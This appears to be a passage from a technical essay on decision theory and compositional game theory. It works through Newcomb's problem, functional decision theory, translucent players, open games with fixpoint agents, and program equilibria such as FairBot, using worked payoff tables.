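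Even then, the agent learns from exploration only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants somebody who won't steal. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the theft may be profitable, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may not think it worth punishing. But if the agent concluded from this that stealing is profitable and did it regularly, the interviewer wouldn't hire it.

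*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives a more everyday example. In a test, a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and the test may well favour careful driving. But once such cars are common and people know that they are always careful, some drivers will cut them off. The careful policy is then slower and less safe than the test suggested.

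Bell and colleagues model such cases by letting payoffs depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor knows p but not how the agent's random choice will turn out, and it fills the opaque box with probability p. The full box holds 10 and the transparent box holds 5. One-boxing then brings 10p on average and two-boxing brings 10p + 5. The average for the whole policy is

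p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing brings | Two-boxing brings | Policy brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 9.75 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |

An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that prefers one-boxing is in the first row. When it experiments with two-boxing, it gets 14.5 on average, so it comes to prefer two-boxing and moves to the last row, where it averages 5.25 instead of 9.75. Further experiments won't make it prefer one-boxing again, because two-boxing is better by 5 in every row.

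Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, its policy can only settle on one that is "ratifiable", meaning that every action the policy takes is best given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to two-box always. In some other problems, such as Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy agent that keeps exploring never settles, because the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. If the agent stops exploring early enough, a weaker theorem applies. That theorem doesn't rule out one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so an agent that explores less can end up with more money.

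The learned values are accurate as long as the agent's policy stays fixed. The 14.5 in the first row is exactly what the agent gets on average by two-boxing once without changing its policy. This is the same comparison as in a unilateral deviation. Bell and colleagues make the connection explicit for symmetric games: if an agent's opponent uses the same policy as the agent, that policy is ratifiable exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. The values mislead the agent only when it uses them to choose a policy, because the predictor responds to the policy.

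The result also depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it predicts each act with 90% accuracy, including the random ones, one-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and two-boxing has one of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, so an agent that learns by trial and error will one-box.

An alternative is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues think this avoids the problem in principle but are unsure how practical it is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds an agent for simple problems of this kind. The agent considers several possible accounts of how its policy affects its payoffs and plans for the one with the lowest expected payoff.

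### Players whose deviations may show

The payoff of an unchosen action can come from a player's beliefs, as well as from a given function or from experience. Standard game theory treats players as opaque, so if one player changes strategy, nobody else notices in time to react. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops this assumption. In one example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a larger loss p. Each firm believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too. If a firm expects the other to sue only after a leak, suing brings it a gain of r and an expected loss of pε. With r = 1, p = 20 and ε = 0.1, the expected loss is 2, so it is better not to sue.

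To make this exact, Halpern and Pass describe a set of possible states, each of which fixes every player's strategy. A "closest-state function" f takes a state, a player and an alternative strategy, and returns the state that would result if the player switched. The player must use the alternative strategy in the new state, and if the player was already using it, the state must not change. If f also leaves the other players' strategies and beliefs unchanged, the switch is a unilateral deviation and the results agree with the standard theory.

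In this model, players are certain of their own strategies, so evidential decision theory would divide zero by zero when evaluating an unchosen action. Halpern and Pass avoid this because f maps each state the player considers possible to another state and transfers the original state's probability to it.

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Row intends to cooperate and believes that Column will cooperate with probability 0.8. Row also believes that if it switched to defecting, Column would notice with probability 0.6 and defect in response. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Row has three possibilities to consider:

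| What Row considers possible | Probability | Row's payoff from cooperating | Row's payoff if it switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column cooperates but would notice a switch | 0.48 | 3 | 1 |
| Column cooperates and would not notice | 0.32 | 3 | 5 |
| Column defects in any case | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected payoff | | 2.4 | 2.28 |

Row should cooperate, even though defecting is better against either of Column's moves. If Row believed that Column would never notice, defecting would be worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, and Row should defect.

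In general, let α be the probability of being noticed and β the probability that Column cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3β and defecting is worth 1 + 4(1 − α)β, so Row should cooperate when

4αβ ≥ 1 + β.

For β = 0.8, α must be at least 0.5625. If β is below one third, cooperation isn't worthwhile even if Column is certain to notice. Capraro and Halpern use a version in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Their condition for cooperating is αβb ≥ c, so if b is ten times c and β is 0.8, a 12.5% chance of being noticed is enough.

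A selection function can handle such a player without any change. The two expected payoffs, 2.4 and 2.28, form a function from Row's moves to results, and argmax selects "cooperate". But Capucci's map can't produce this function from the payoff table and a pair of strategies, because it always holds Column's strategy fixed. Building the function also requires Row's beliefs about how Column would react.

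These beliefs may be false. Capraro and Halpern stress that their results don't depend on what the other player would actually do. They suggest that people acquire such beliefs in daily life, where guilt often shows, and carry them into anonymous experiments, where they are arguably out of place. This would explain Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky's finding that 90% of people defect when they know the other player's choice but only 63% defect when they don't. But Capraro and Halpern had no measurements of α, and they acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, explains the same general patterns of cooperation in the games they study.

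Halpern and Pass show that even if players may hold any beliefs about others' reactions, no beliefs can justify a strategy whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can bring 3 and defecting can bring as little as 1, so beliefs can justify cooperation. In another game, two players each name a number from 1 to 3. Both receive the smaller number, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 brings at most 1, while any other number brings at least 1.5, so neither player should name 1. Once both have ruled it out, naming 2 brings at most 2 and naming 3 brings at least 2.5, so both should name 3, whatever they believe about each other's reactions.

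A modeller could instead represent the leak as part of the game, with a wire from Row's decision to Column's. Halpern and Pass considered this and found it surprisingly hard. Column's reaction might also leak, then Row's reaction to that, and so on. It is also unclear what it means to intend a move that one may still revise. A closest-state function lets the modeller skip these steps and specify only the final result. But if Row is a deterministic program, this result is a state in which the program gives an output that its code rules out. The two conditions on f don't determine what else would be different in that state.

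## When one algorithm is computed in two places

A program takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. To work out what it would have got by taking one, we have to decide what else to change besides its output. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compares decision theories by how much of the world they alter to fit the supposed action. Evidential decision theory alters everything that correlates with the action, and causal decision theory alters only the action's effects. Functional decision theory, a newer proposal, falls between the two.

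The disagreement is sharpest when the predictor runs the agent's own program. Two string diagrams of this case can be equal as maps yet lead to opposite advice.

### Two drawings of the same map

Let s describe the situation, and let f be the function that the agent's program computes, which maps a description to "one-box" or "two-box". The predictor runs the same program on the same s. Write u(a, p) for the payoff when the agent does a and the predictor predicted p. As before, one-boxing brings 1000 if predicted and 0 if not, and two-boxing brings 1 if predicted and 1001 if not.

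In the "separate runs" diagram, we copy s and run f on each copy. One output is the action and the other is the prediction:

s ↦ (s, s) ↦ (f(s), f(s)) ↦ u(f(s), f(s))

In the "shared run" diagram, we run f once and copy its output:

s ↦ f(s) ↦ (f(s), f(s)) ↦ u(f(s), f(s))

Since f is deterministic, copying its input and running f on each copy is the same map as running f once and copying the output, so the two diagrams are equal.

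We model the agent doing a by surgery, replacing the box that computes its action with the constant a. With separate runs, the predictor's box is unchanged, so the payoff is u(a, f(s)). With a shared run, the replaced box supplies both the action and the prediction, so the payoff is u(a, a).

| Supposed action | Separate runs, if f two-boxes | Separate runs, if f one-boxes | Shared run |
|---|---|---|---|
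| One-box | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Two-box | 1 | 1001 | 1 |

With separate runs, two-boxing is better by 1 whatever f does, but with a shared run, one-boxing wins by 1000 to 1. So equal maps can have different counterfactuals. This follows from just the definitions of a deterministic map and of surgery.

The expressions 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 have the same value, but changing the first 2 to a 3 gives 5 in the first and 6 in the second. Surgery also acts on an expression, and the expression's value alone doesn't determine the result.

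If f tossed a coin, we could tell the diagrams apart by watching the games, because the prediction would be wrong half the time with separate runs and never with a shared run. A deterministic f behaves the same in both diagrams, so we can't tell from past games which diagram to use.

### Surgery comes before interpretation

The mathematics of causal models already allows for this. In *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery* (2018), an intervention is an operation on formal diagrams, and a separate step turns the altered diagram into probabilities. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) also treats causal effects as syntax, with rules that hold in every model. The syntax doesn't make the box f deterministic, so our two drawings are different diagrams. They become equal only when interpreted, which happens after the intervention. Lorenz and Tull don't require this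 strict separation, but their definition of a causal model includes the diagram, so they would also count two models here.

We could instead treat the determinism of f as a rule for redrawing diagrams. The two drawings would then count as the same diagram, and "replace the agent's run of f" would no longer have a definite result, because the result would depend on which drawing we used. "Replace f wherever it occurs" would still have a definite result, since it gives u(a, a) in both drawings.

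A causal theorist can escape this by giving the boxes different names, "agent" and "predictor", and interpreting both as the same function. In the framework of Englberger and Dhami, every variable has its own box, so a model with separate variables for the action and the prediction already has separate names for them. But giving the boxes separate names assumes that one could change without the other, which is what the two sides disagree about.

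We also can't merge boxes whenever their outputs match. Suppose an unrelated program happens to print "two-box". Its input is fixed, so its output is too, and producing a fixed value twice is equal to producing it once and copying it. We could therefore redraw the unrelated output as a copy of the agent's, and surgery would then change both. We can't tell from the maps alone whether two deterministic programs agree by coincidence or for a reason.

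### Intervening on the function

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) recommends the shared run. In its proposal, an agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results, supposing for each output that the function returns it wherever it is computed. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the same idea, with all instances of the function varying together in the scenarios the agent imagines.

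They call the relation behind this "subjunctive dependence". If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other and they may have no common cause. By contrast, if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

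The formal rule reuses surgery. Write V for utility and E for its expected value. Then the two theories choose the action a that maximises

E(V | do(action = a)) in causal decision theory,

E(V | do(f(s) = a)) in functional decision theory.

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the second rule gives 0.99 × 1000 = 990 for one-boxing and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1001 = 11 for two-boxing. Evidential decision theory gives the same numbers here but a different answer in the smoking lesion problem. Under the second rule, the agent smokes, because the gene doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so replacing that function's output leaves the risk of cancer unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares thus have a reason to one-box and to smoke that can't be derived from the numbers in the two problems.

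A causal theorist will argue that two-boxing is better in each column of the payoff table. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison assumes the agent's choice can change while the prediction stays fixed, which they liken to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If we instead require the choice and the prediction to match, one-boxing is better. They argue that each method of building counterfactuals has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't decide between the methods. That seems right, though a causal theorist can answer that calculators do malfunction, and that supposing a different act while the function stays the same is no stranger than supposing a malfunction.

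Their stronger argument concerns Death in Damascus. Suppose Death can predict everything except a truly random coin, which costs $1, and the agent values survival at $1,000,000. A causal agent that expects to stay in Damascus with probability q also expects Death to be there with probability q. When it evaluates each city, it treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, so the better city appears to offer at least a 50% chance of survival. The coin offers exactly 50%, so the agent won't pay $1 for it, even though it believes it will certainly die without the coin. This choice is hard to defend because it rests on odds the agent doesn't believe.

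### Which input does the predictor use?

The derivation assumed that the agent and the predictor run f on the same s. This assumption matters once the agent sees something before it chooses. A causal or evidential agent uses what it sees to update its beliefs about the world, whereas a functional agent uses it to change which value of f it varies.

Take the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that fills the large box if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing that box full. An agent that sees a full box varies f(full) and leaves f(empty) alone. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent would two-box if it saw an empty box. Then setting f(full) to "one-box" is worth

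0.99 × 1000 + 0.01 × 1 = 990.01,

and setting it to "two-box" is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1001 = 11.

So the agent takes only the large box and leaves the extra 1 behind in plain sight.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free, and the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box if the simulation chose the right one. The agent can see the bomb and a note from the predictor saying that she expected the agent to choose right. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because if f returned "left", the simulation would also have chosen left and there would be no bomb. MacAskill holds that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

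Defenders answer that agents who would go left save $100 each time and almost never meet a bomb, but critics reply that the agent in the story has met one. This is the same dispute as the one between the two diagrams, except that the shared run looks much less attractive here.

However, the recommendation depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw the same bomb and note, it computed f on the same input as the agent. If it saw neither, the inputs differ, and functional decision theory recommends returning "left" on the simulation's input and "right" on seeing the bomb.

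### Supposing that f(s) is something else

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of what would follow if f(s) were different from what it is. They call this the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory. Their rule therefore takes a finished dependency graph as input, like the one in Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares think finding a method for drawing this graph is perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. They regard the problem as technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

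They also considered asking what would happen if the agent used some other function g. But the predictor predicts f. To keep the prediction in line with the action, one would have to suppose that everybody who predicts f predicts as if f behaved like g, and this brings back the impossible supposition. (Taylor's policy-dependent source code avoids it, at the cost of a different history.)

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the supposition can work. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If f returned "two-box" when it doesn't, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz adds that an agent making this supposition presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something they imply, so its beliefs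 would violate the laws of probability.

Surgery on a graph partly answers both objections, because the altered graph is consistent. But Schwarz also asks how far the change should spread. If f gave a different answer to this problem, would it still give the same answers to others? Surgery can't answer that question, because the answer has to be in the graph already.

In one of Schwarz's examples, the change extends to the agent's own existence. Someone is deciding whether to have children. They know that having children would make them miserable, but they would rather exist miserably than not exist. Their father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory, so if the theory's output were "don't have children", they would probably not exist. The theory therefore recommends having children, even though this will make them miserable.

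Schwarz wonders why one shouldn't instead suppose something merely false, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses a in this problem". Such agents are possible, so this supposition isn't contradictory. If it were true, a predictor who had studied the agent would presumably have noticed the difference, but the father's decision would be the same.

### When do two processes compute the same function?

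Even with a complete theory of impossible suppositions, we would still have to find every place where f occurs. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether a machine is running a particular algorithm. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows the same digits but adds a minus sign when the ordinary one has none and omits it when the ordinary one has one. If people in the foreign country write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, the two calculators compute the same sum in different notations. If they use the sign as we do, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum. Since the machine is the same in either case, MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor ran your algorithm, and so whether you should one-box, depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read symbols.

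Commenters on *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a later critique, answer that the notation makes no difference if the output of one process tells you the output of the other. In one comment, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its twin. The agent's program is written in C, and the twin's is written in a version of C that swaps the roles of upper-case and lower-case letters. Translating a program between the two languages provably never changes its behaviour. The agent can therefore deduce that if it cooperates, its twin will too, and that if it defects, its twin will defect, without having to decide whether the two programs are "really" the same.

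This reply deals with the minus sign. In a diagram, we run f once, copy the output, and flip the sign with a box on one branch. Surgery on f then changes both displays, regardless of how anyone reads them.

It is less convincing as a general test, because once we know what two deterministic programs print, we can always "deduce" one output from the other. If an agent in fact two-boxes and a thermostat prints "on", then "if the agent two-boxes, the thermostat prints 'on'" is true, and so is "if the agent one-boxes, the thermostat prints 'off'", because its first half is false. The deduction must rely on how the programs work, not on what they print. The spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem show how hard this is to guarantee. The commenters admit that the test works only for programs that take enough effort to run that one would notice a shortcut. They think this is sufficient, because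 an agent that is still deliberating doesn't yet know its own output.

The opposite worry is that a theory may find too few copies. MacAskill notes that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their algorithm. For example, a predictor might ask only where you come from, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Functional decision theory would then apparently treat the prediction like the smoking lesion and recommend two-boxing. Yet many people favour one-boxing because one-boxers get rich, and they don't care how the predictor works.

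Models of a person range from crude ones based only on nationality to full simulations of their mind, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny step along this range should reverse the advice. A sudden reversal isn't a flaw in itself, because causal decision theory's advice can also reverse after a small change in some probability. The difficulty is that nobody can say where the reversal happens. Soares and Fallenstein met the same problem with programs that act on a rough model of the agent.

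Defenders of the theory rightly point out that causal graphs also rest on notions nobody has fully explained, such as intervention. In practice, though, an experimenter can test an arrow from smoking to cancer by randomly assigning people to smoke or not, while nobody can make f return a different value on s and see which other programs' outputs change too.

### Copying a strategy in an open game

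Compositional game theory can also express a shared run. In open games with agency, each stage of a game receives its strategy on a wire from above, and joining two stages leaves two wires. The modeller can attach a process to these wires. Capucci and colleagues call this reparametrisation and use it to create dependencies between parts of a game that are causally far apart. One such process, "clone", takes a single move m and outputs (m, m), one copy for each stage.

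For Newcomb's problem, let the first stage set the prediction to m₁ and let the second stage take the boxes according to m₂, with payoff u(m₂, m₁). The result depends on what the modeller attaches to the two strategy wires:

| Control of the two wires | Payoffs that the agent compares | Agent's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent controls only m₂ | 0 and 1, or 1000 and 1001 | Two-box |
| The agent controls both and may set them differently | 1000, 0, 1001 and 1 | Set the prediction to "one-box", then two-box |
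| The agent makes one move, which "clone" copies to both | 1000 and 1 | One-box |

The stages and the payoff function are the same in every row. In the last row, a deviation changes both the prediction and the action. It is still unilateral, since only one player changes strategy, but it moves along the diagonal of the payoff table instead of down a column.

The modeller has to copy the strategy before splitting the payoff function into separate feedback for each stage. Capucci illustrates this with a game in which one player moves in the first and third stages and another player moves in between. If the modeller converts the three stages separately, the first player becomes two players who can't coordinate. Likewise, suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem two-boxes as predicted. If the modeller splits the payoff function first, neither stage's feedback includes the 1000 for one-boxing as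 predicted, and copying the strategy afterwards doesn't restore it.

Capucci and colleagues introduce "clone" to model players who can't tell two positions in a game tree apart. The same idea might justify the copy in Newcomb's problem, because the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. The critique that prompted the comments about C rejects this justification. Its author claims to know that he isn't the simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation is not. A commenter replies that if the agent can notice such a difference and the difference influences its decision, the simulation is a poor predictor.

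Whichever of them is right, the modeller has to settle the question before drawing the game. In the trees of Capucci and colleagues, the modeller labels each position to show which positions a player can't distinguish. An open game computes the correct deviation once the modeller has declared that two stages share a strategy, but it has no operation for discovering whether they do.

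## Predictors and players that read each other's programs

In an open game, a modeller can make the predictor in Newcomb's problem share the agent's strategy. The modeller can also treat the predictor as a separate player who wants its prediction to come true. The prediction then depends on the action, and if the agent can see the prediction, the action may also depend on the prediction. Two programs that read each other's code can form a similar loop, since each may base its output on the other's. Open games have difficulty with such loops because their wires can bend in only one direction.

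### Why wires bend only one way

In a box without players, the play function computes the forward output from the input from the past, so the output never depends on anything from the future. Only the coplay function can use inputs from both the past and the future.

The bend that returns payoffs to the players is a box of this kind. It takes a value x from the past, and its coplay function passes the same x back.

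The opposite bend would have to take a value arriving from the future and send it forward. But a box of this shape has no input from the past, so its play function always outputs the same value. It could output "one-box" every time, but its output couldn't depend on what the agent is going to do.

Players, unlike boxes, choose their strategies with future results in mind. In *The algebra of predicting agents*, Bolt, Hedges and Winschel (2018) therefore try to replace the missing bend with a player who aims to predict a future value.

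### A player who wants to be right

A fixpoint of a function is a value that the function sends to itself. The fixpoint selection function accepts exactly these values:

fix(k) = the set of all x in X such that k(x) = x

The fixpoint selection function applies when moves and results come from the same set, as they do for the judge who only wants to have voted for the winner. If this judge's vote decides the contest, both votes are fixpoints. If A wins either way, only a vote for A is a fixpoint. Unlike argmax, the function can therefore accept one move and reject another that leads to the same result.

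In a context that swaps the two contestants, neither vote is a fixpoint. Hedges and colleagues used a variant that accepts every move in this case, because a judge who can't succeed is equally satisfied with anything. The definition above returns the empty set instead, so a game may have no equilibrium just because one player has an impossible aim. A companion paper, *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015), suggests calling players who look for fixpoints "reflexive agents", because they do inside the model what the economist does outside it.

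The fixpoint agent is an open game with one player, who uses this selection function and observes nothing. The player names a value x and later receives k(x), the resulting value. The strategy x is an equilibrium exactly when x = k(x). The agent has the same two wires as the missing bend, and in equilibrium both wires carry the same value.

When two fixpoint agents face each other, each tries to name what the other names, so the equilibria are the pairs in which they agree. Bolt and colleagues compare this to the standard puzzle of two people who have to choose the same meeting place in New York.

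### A wire that works only in equilibrium

Bolt and colleagues compare a straight wire with a "snake", a wire that bends back and then forward again in the shape of an S. If both bends were ordinary wiring, pulling the S straight would change nothing, but in their snake one bend is a fixpoint agent.

Suppose the value x enters the snake and the fixpoint agent names x′. The agent sends x′ forward as the snake's output, while x travels round the ordinary bend and returns to the agent as the value it should have named. The agent's strategy is in equilibrium only if x′ = x, so in equilibrium the snake outputs its input, as a straight wire would, but it outputs the wrong value if the agent names anything else.

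Game theorists are mostly interested in equilibria, so Bolt and colleagues tried to ignore the wrong values by counting two games as equivalent if they behave alike in every equilibrium. The snake is then equivalent to the straight wire, but swapping equivalent pieces inside a larger game may produce a game that isn't equivalent to the original. Their explanation is that whether a strategy is an equilibrium depends on what happens when a player departs from it, since players ask "What if I played a different strategy?"

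The five-and-ten problem gives a small example, which is not in their paper. A player picks 5 or 10, and a wire carries the pick to a box that pays the player that amount. With a straight wire, the only equilibrium is to pick 10. With a snake in its place, the box pays whatever amount the fixpoint agent has named:

| Player picks | Agent names | Player gets | Player would get by switching | Equilibrium |
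|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No, the agent is wrong |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No, the agent is wrong |

In the second row, the player takes the five and has no reason to switch, because switching would not change the named amount. The agent has named the right amount, but the player is in an equilibrium that the straight wire rules out.

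### Newcomb's problem with a predicting player

We can work out Newcomb's problem from Bolt and colleagues' definitions, though they don't discuss it. Let the predictor be a fixpoint agent and the player an ordinary maximiser. They move in parallel, so neither sees the other's choice. A payoff box then returns the player's action to the predictor and the money to the player.

The rule for parallel play gives each of them a function. If the player's strategy is a, the predictor's function sends every prediction to a, so the only acceptable prediction is a. If the prediction is p, the player's function sends each action to its payoff in the column for p. There are four combinations to check:

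| Prediction | Action | Player gets | Player would get by switching | Prediction correct | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 1000 | 1001 | Yes | No |
| One-box | Two-box | 1001 | 1000 | No | No |
| Two-box | One-box | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| Two-box | Two-box | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The only equilibrium is two-boxing, with a payoff of 1. The prediction is correct in this equilibrium, as it is in Di Lavore and Román's evidential model, which recommends one-boxing. Their comparator also forces the prediction to match when we evaluate the other action, whereas the fixpoint agent's prediction is a strategy that the equilibrium test holds fixed while the player deviates. In the first row, the test therefore counts the payoff of 1001 that the player would get by deviating, even though that deviation would make the prediction wrong.

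### Letting the predictor see the action

Now let the predictor move second, with a wire that carries the action to it. The predictor's strategy is a function π from actions to predictions, and the player's function becomes

k′(a) = the payoff of action a when the prediction is π(a).

With two actions, the predictor has four strategies:

| Predictor's strategy | k′(one-box) | k′(two-box) | Player's best action | Prediction correct for that action |
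|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action | 1000 | 1 | One-box | Yes |
| Always say "two-box" | 0 | 1 | Two-box | Yes |
| Always say "one-box" | 1000 | 1001 | Two-box | No |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 1001 | Two-box | No |

This calculation, which is also not in the paper, gives two equilibria. In one, the player one-boxes and gets 1000. In the other, the player two-boxes and gets 1, because the predictor would say "two-box" even after seeing the player one-box. That prediction would be wrong, but the test checks the predictor only at the action the player actually takes, as with the empty threat in the entry game.

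The remedy is also the same. If we require the predictor to be right after every action, its only possible strategy is to repeat the action, and one-boxing is the best choice, with a payoff of 1000.

The model puts the predictor second, although in the story it fills the box first. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, a forum post, argues that for many situations the flow of information matters more than chronological order. Game theorists already call two moves simultaneous when neither player knows the other's, regardless of when each move is made. By this standard, a predictor that knows the action moves after it in "strategic time", even if it filled the box yesterday. A causal theorist will reply that a wire from the action to the box represents an influence that the story rules out. I think the reply is right about the story's physics, but the modeller still needs some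 way to draw a predictor that would have been right whichever action the player took.

### Choosing programs instead of moves

Loops also arise when programs read each other. In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that receives the opponent's source code and returns a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can do better by submitting a different program while the others stay the same. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* calls the program meta-game.

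Every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game reappears in the meta-game, because players can submit programs that ignore the opponent's code and always make the equilibrium move. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. The meta-game also has other equilibria. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the idea in 2004, proposed a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) takes Tennenholtz's program as its starting point.

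This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to one program, such as an added comment, makes the other one defect.

FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. It doesn't check whether the opponent is a copy of itself. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, rather than waiting for each other forever or defecting for lack of a proof.

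1. Suppose PA has a proof of P.
2. PA then also proves that the second FairBot cooperates, so the first one finds a proof and cooperates. The second cooperates for the same reason.
3. Hence P is true. This reasoning uses only the two programs' code, so PA proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and both FairBots cooperate.

The argument has the same form as the one that leads the five-and-ten agent to take the five. It doesn't require identical code, so two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

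*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates this question from a second one, whether a player could gain by replacing FairBot. Here is what various programs get against it:

| Program facing FairBot | Its move | FairBot's move | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Always cooperates | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Always defects | Defect | Defect | 1 |
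| Cooperates, but PA can't prove it | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |

To get 5, a program would have to defect while FairBot cooperates. FairBot would then have proved something false. If PA proves only true statements about these programs, that can't happen, so no program gets more than 3 and the two FairBots are in program equilibrium.

Their moves are not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma itself, because a player who deviates while the other player's *move* stays fixed at "cooperate" gets 5. The meta-game instead holds the other player's *program* fixed, and FairBot's move depends on the program it reads.

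An ordinary open game can represent the meta-game without any new kind of wire. The players' moves are programs, and the payoff box runs the programs on each other's code and looks up the result. Each player's continuation k then maps every program to a payoff, and the loop between the two FairBots stays inside the box. Whoever submits FairBot has already compared payoffs, but the program does not compare them when it runs.

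Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. In its original form, it also searches through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. *Math for AI safety* reports that researchers have now checked Löbian cooperation by machine. It also reports that others prefer programs that simulate their opponents, which they consider more robust and "less mind-bending".

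### Loops in strategic time

*In Strategic Time* distinguishes four relationships between two players' decisions: neither player sees the other's choice, only the first sees the second's, only the second sees the first's, or each tries to base its choice on the other's. Open games can represent all but the last, which the post calls a strategic time loop. The author has the impression that open games lack the backward-to-forward bend precisely to prevent such loops.

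The post argues that studying loops in open games requires adding a module that acts as a "logical crystal ball". The module could search for proofs or consult a reflective oracle. A player bases its choice on the module's answer instead of the other player's actual output, and the answer sometimes but not always matches that output.

They can't always agree, because some loops have no stable outcome. Consider a program that defects if it can prove its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. Suppose it plays against a copy of itself. If there were a proof that the copy cooperates, both programs would defect, and the proof would be wrong. So a sound proof system contains no such proof, and both programs cooperate, but the module can't report that they do.

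Other loops have several stable outcomes. For two FairBots, mutual defection would be just as consistent as mutual cooperation if they couldn't find the Löbian proof. A program with the opposite default, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent defects, defects against its copy by Löb's theorem, although its designer may have wanted to give opponents the benefit of the doubt. The post concludes that one can't keep beliefs and goals in separate parts of such a system, and proposes giving the module a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference.

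*The game semantics of game theory* (Hedges, 2019) supplies the missing bend in another way, by changing what the boxes compute. In its "computable open games", every wire can also carry the value "no answer yet". All wires start with this value, and the boxes recompute their outputs until nothing changes, so what a player observes can depend on the player's own later move.

Hedges tries this on matching pennies, in which the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they differ. The usual game has no equilibrium without randomisation. Here, each player can adopt a rule of waiting for the other's coin before choosing. In one equilibrium, the first player copies the second player's coin and the second plays heads. If both wait, neither coin is ever played. Hedges assumes that players prefer losing to such a deadlock, so both waiting isn't an equilibrium.

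The transparent version of Newcomb's problem fits this framework well, though Hedges doesn't discuss it. In the model, one wire runs from the player's action to the predictor, and another lets the player see the box the predictor fills. The player's function gives 1000 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. A player who waits to see the box before choosing causes a deadlock, because the content of the box depends on the choice. The only equilibrium strategy is to one-box without waiting to look. As before, this advice depends on the modeller having drawn a wire from the action to the prediction.

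### Reflective oracles

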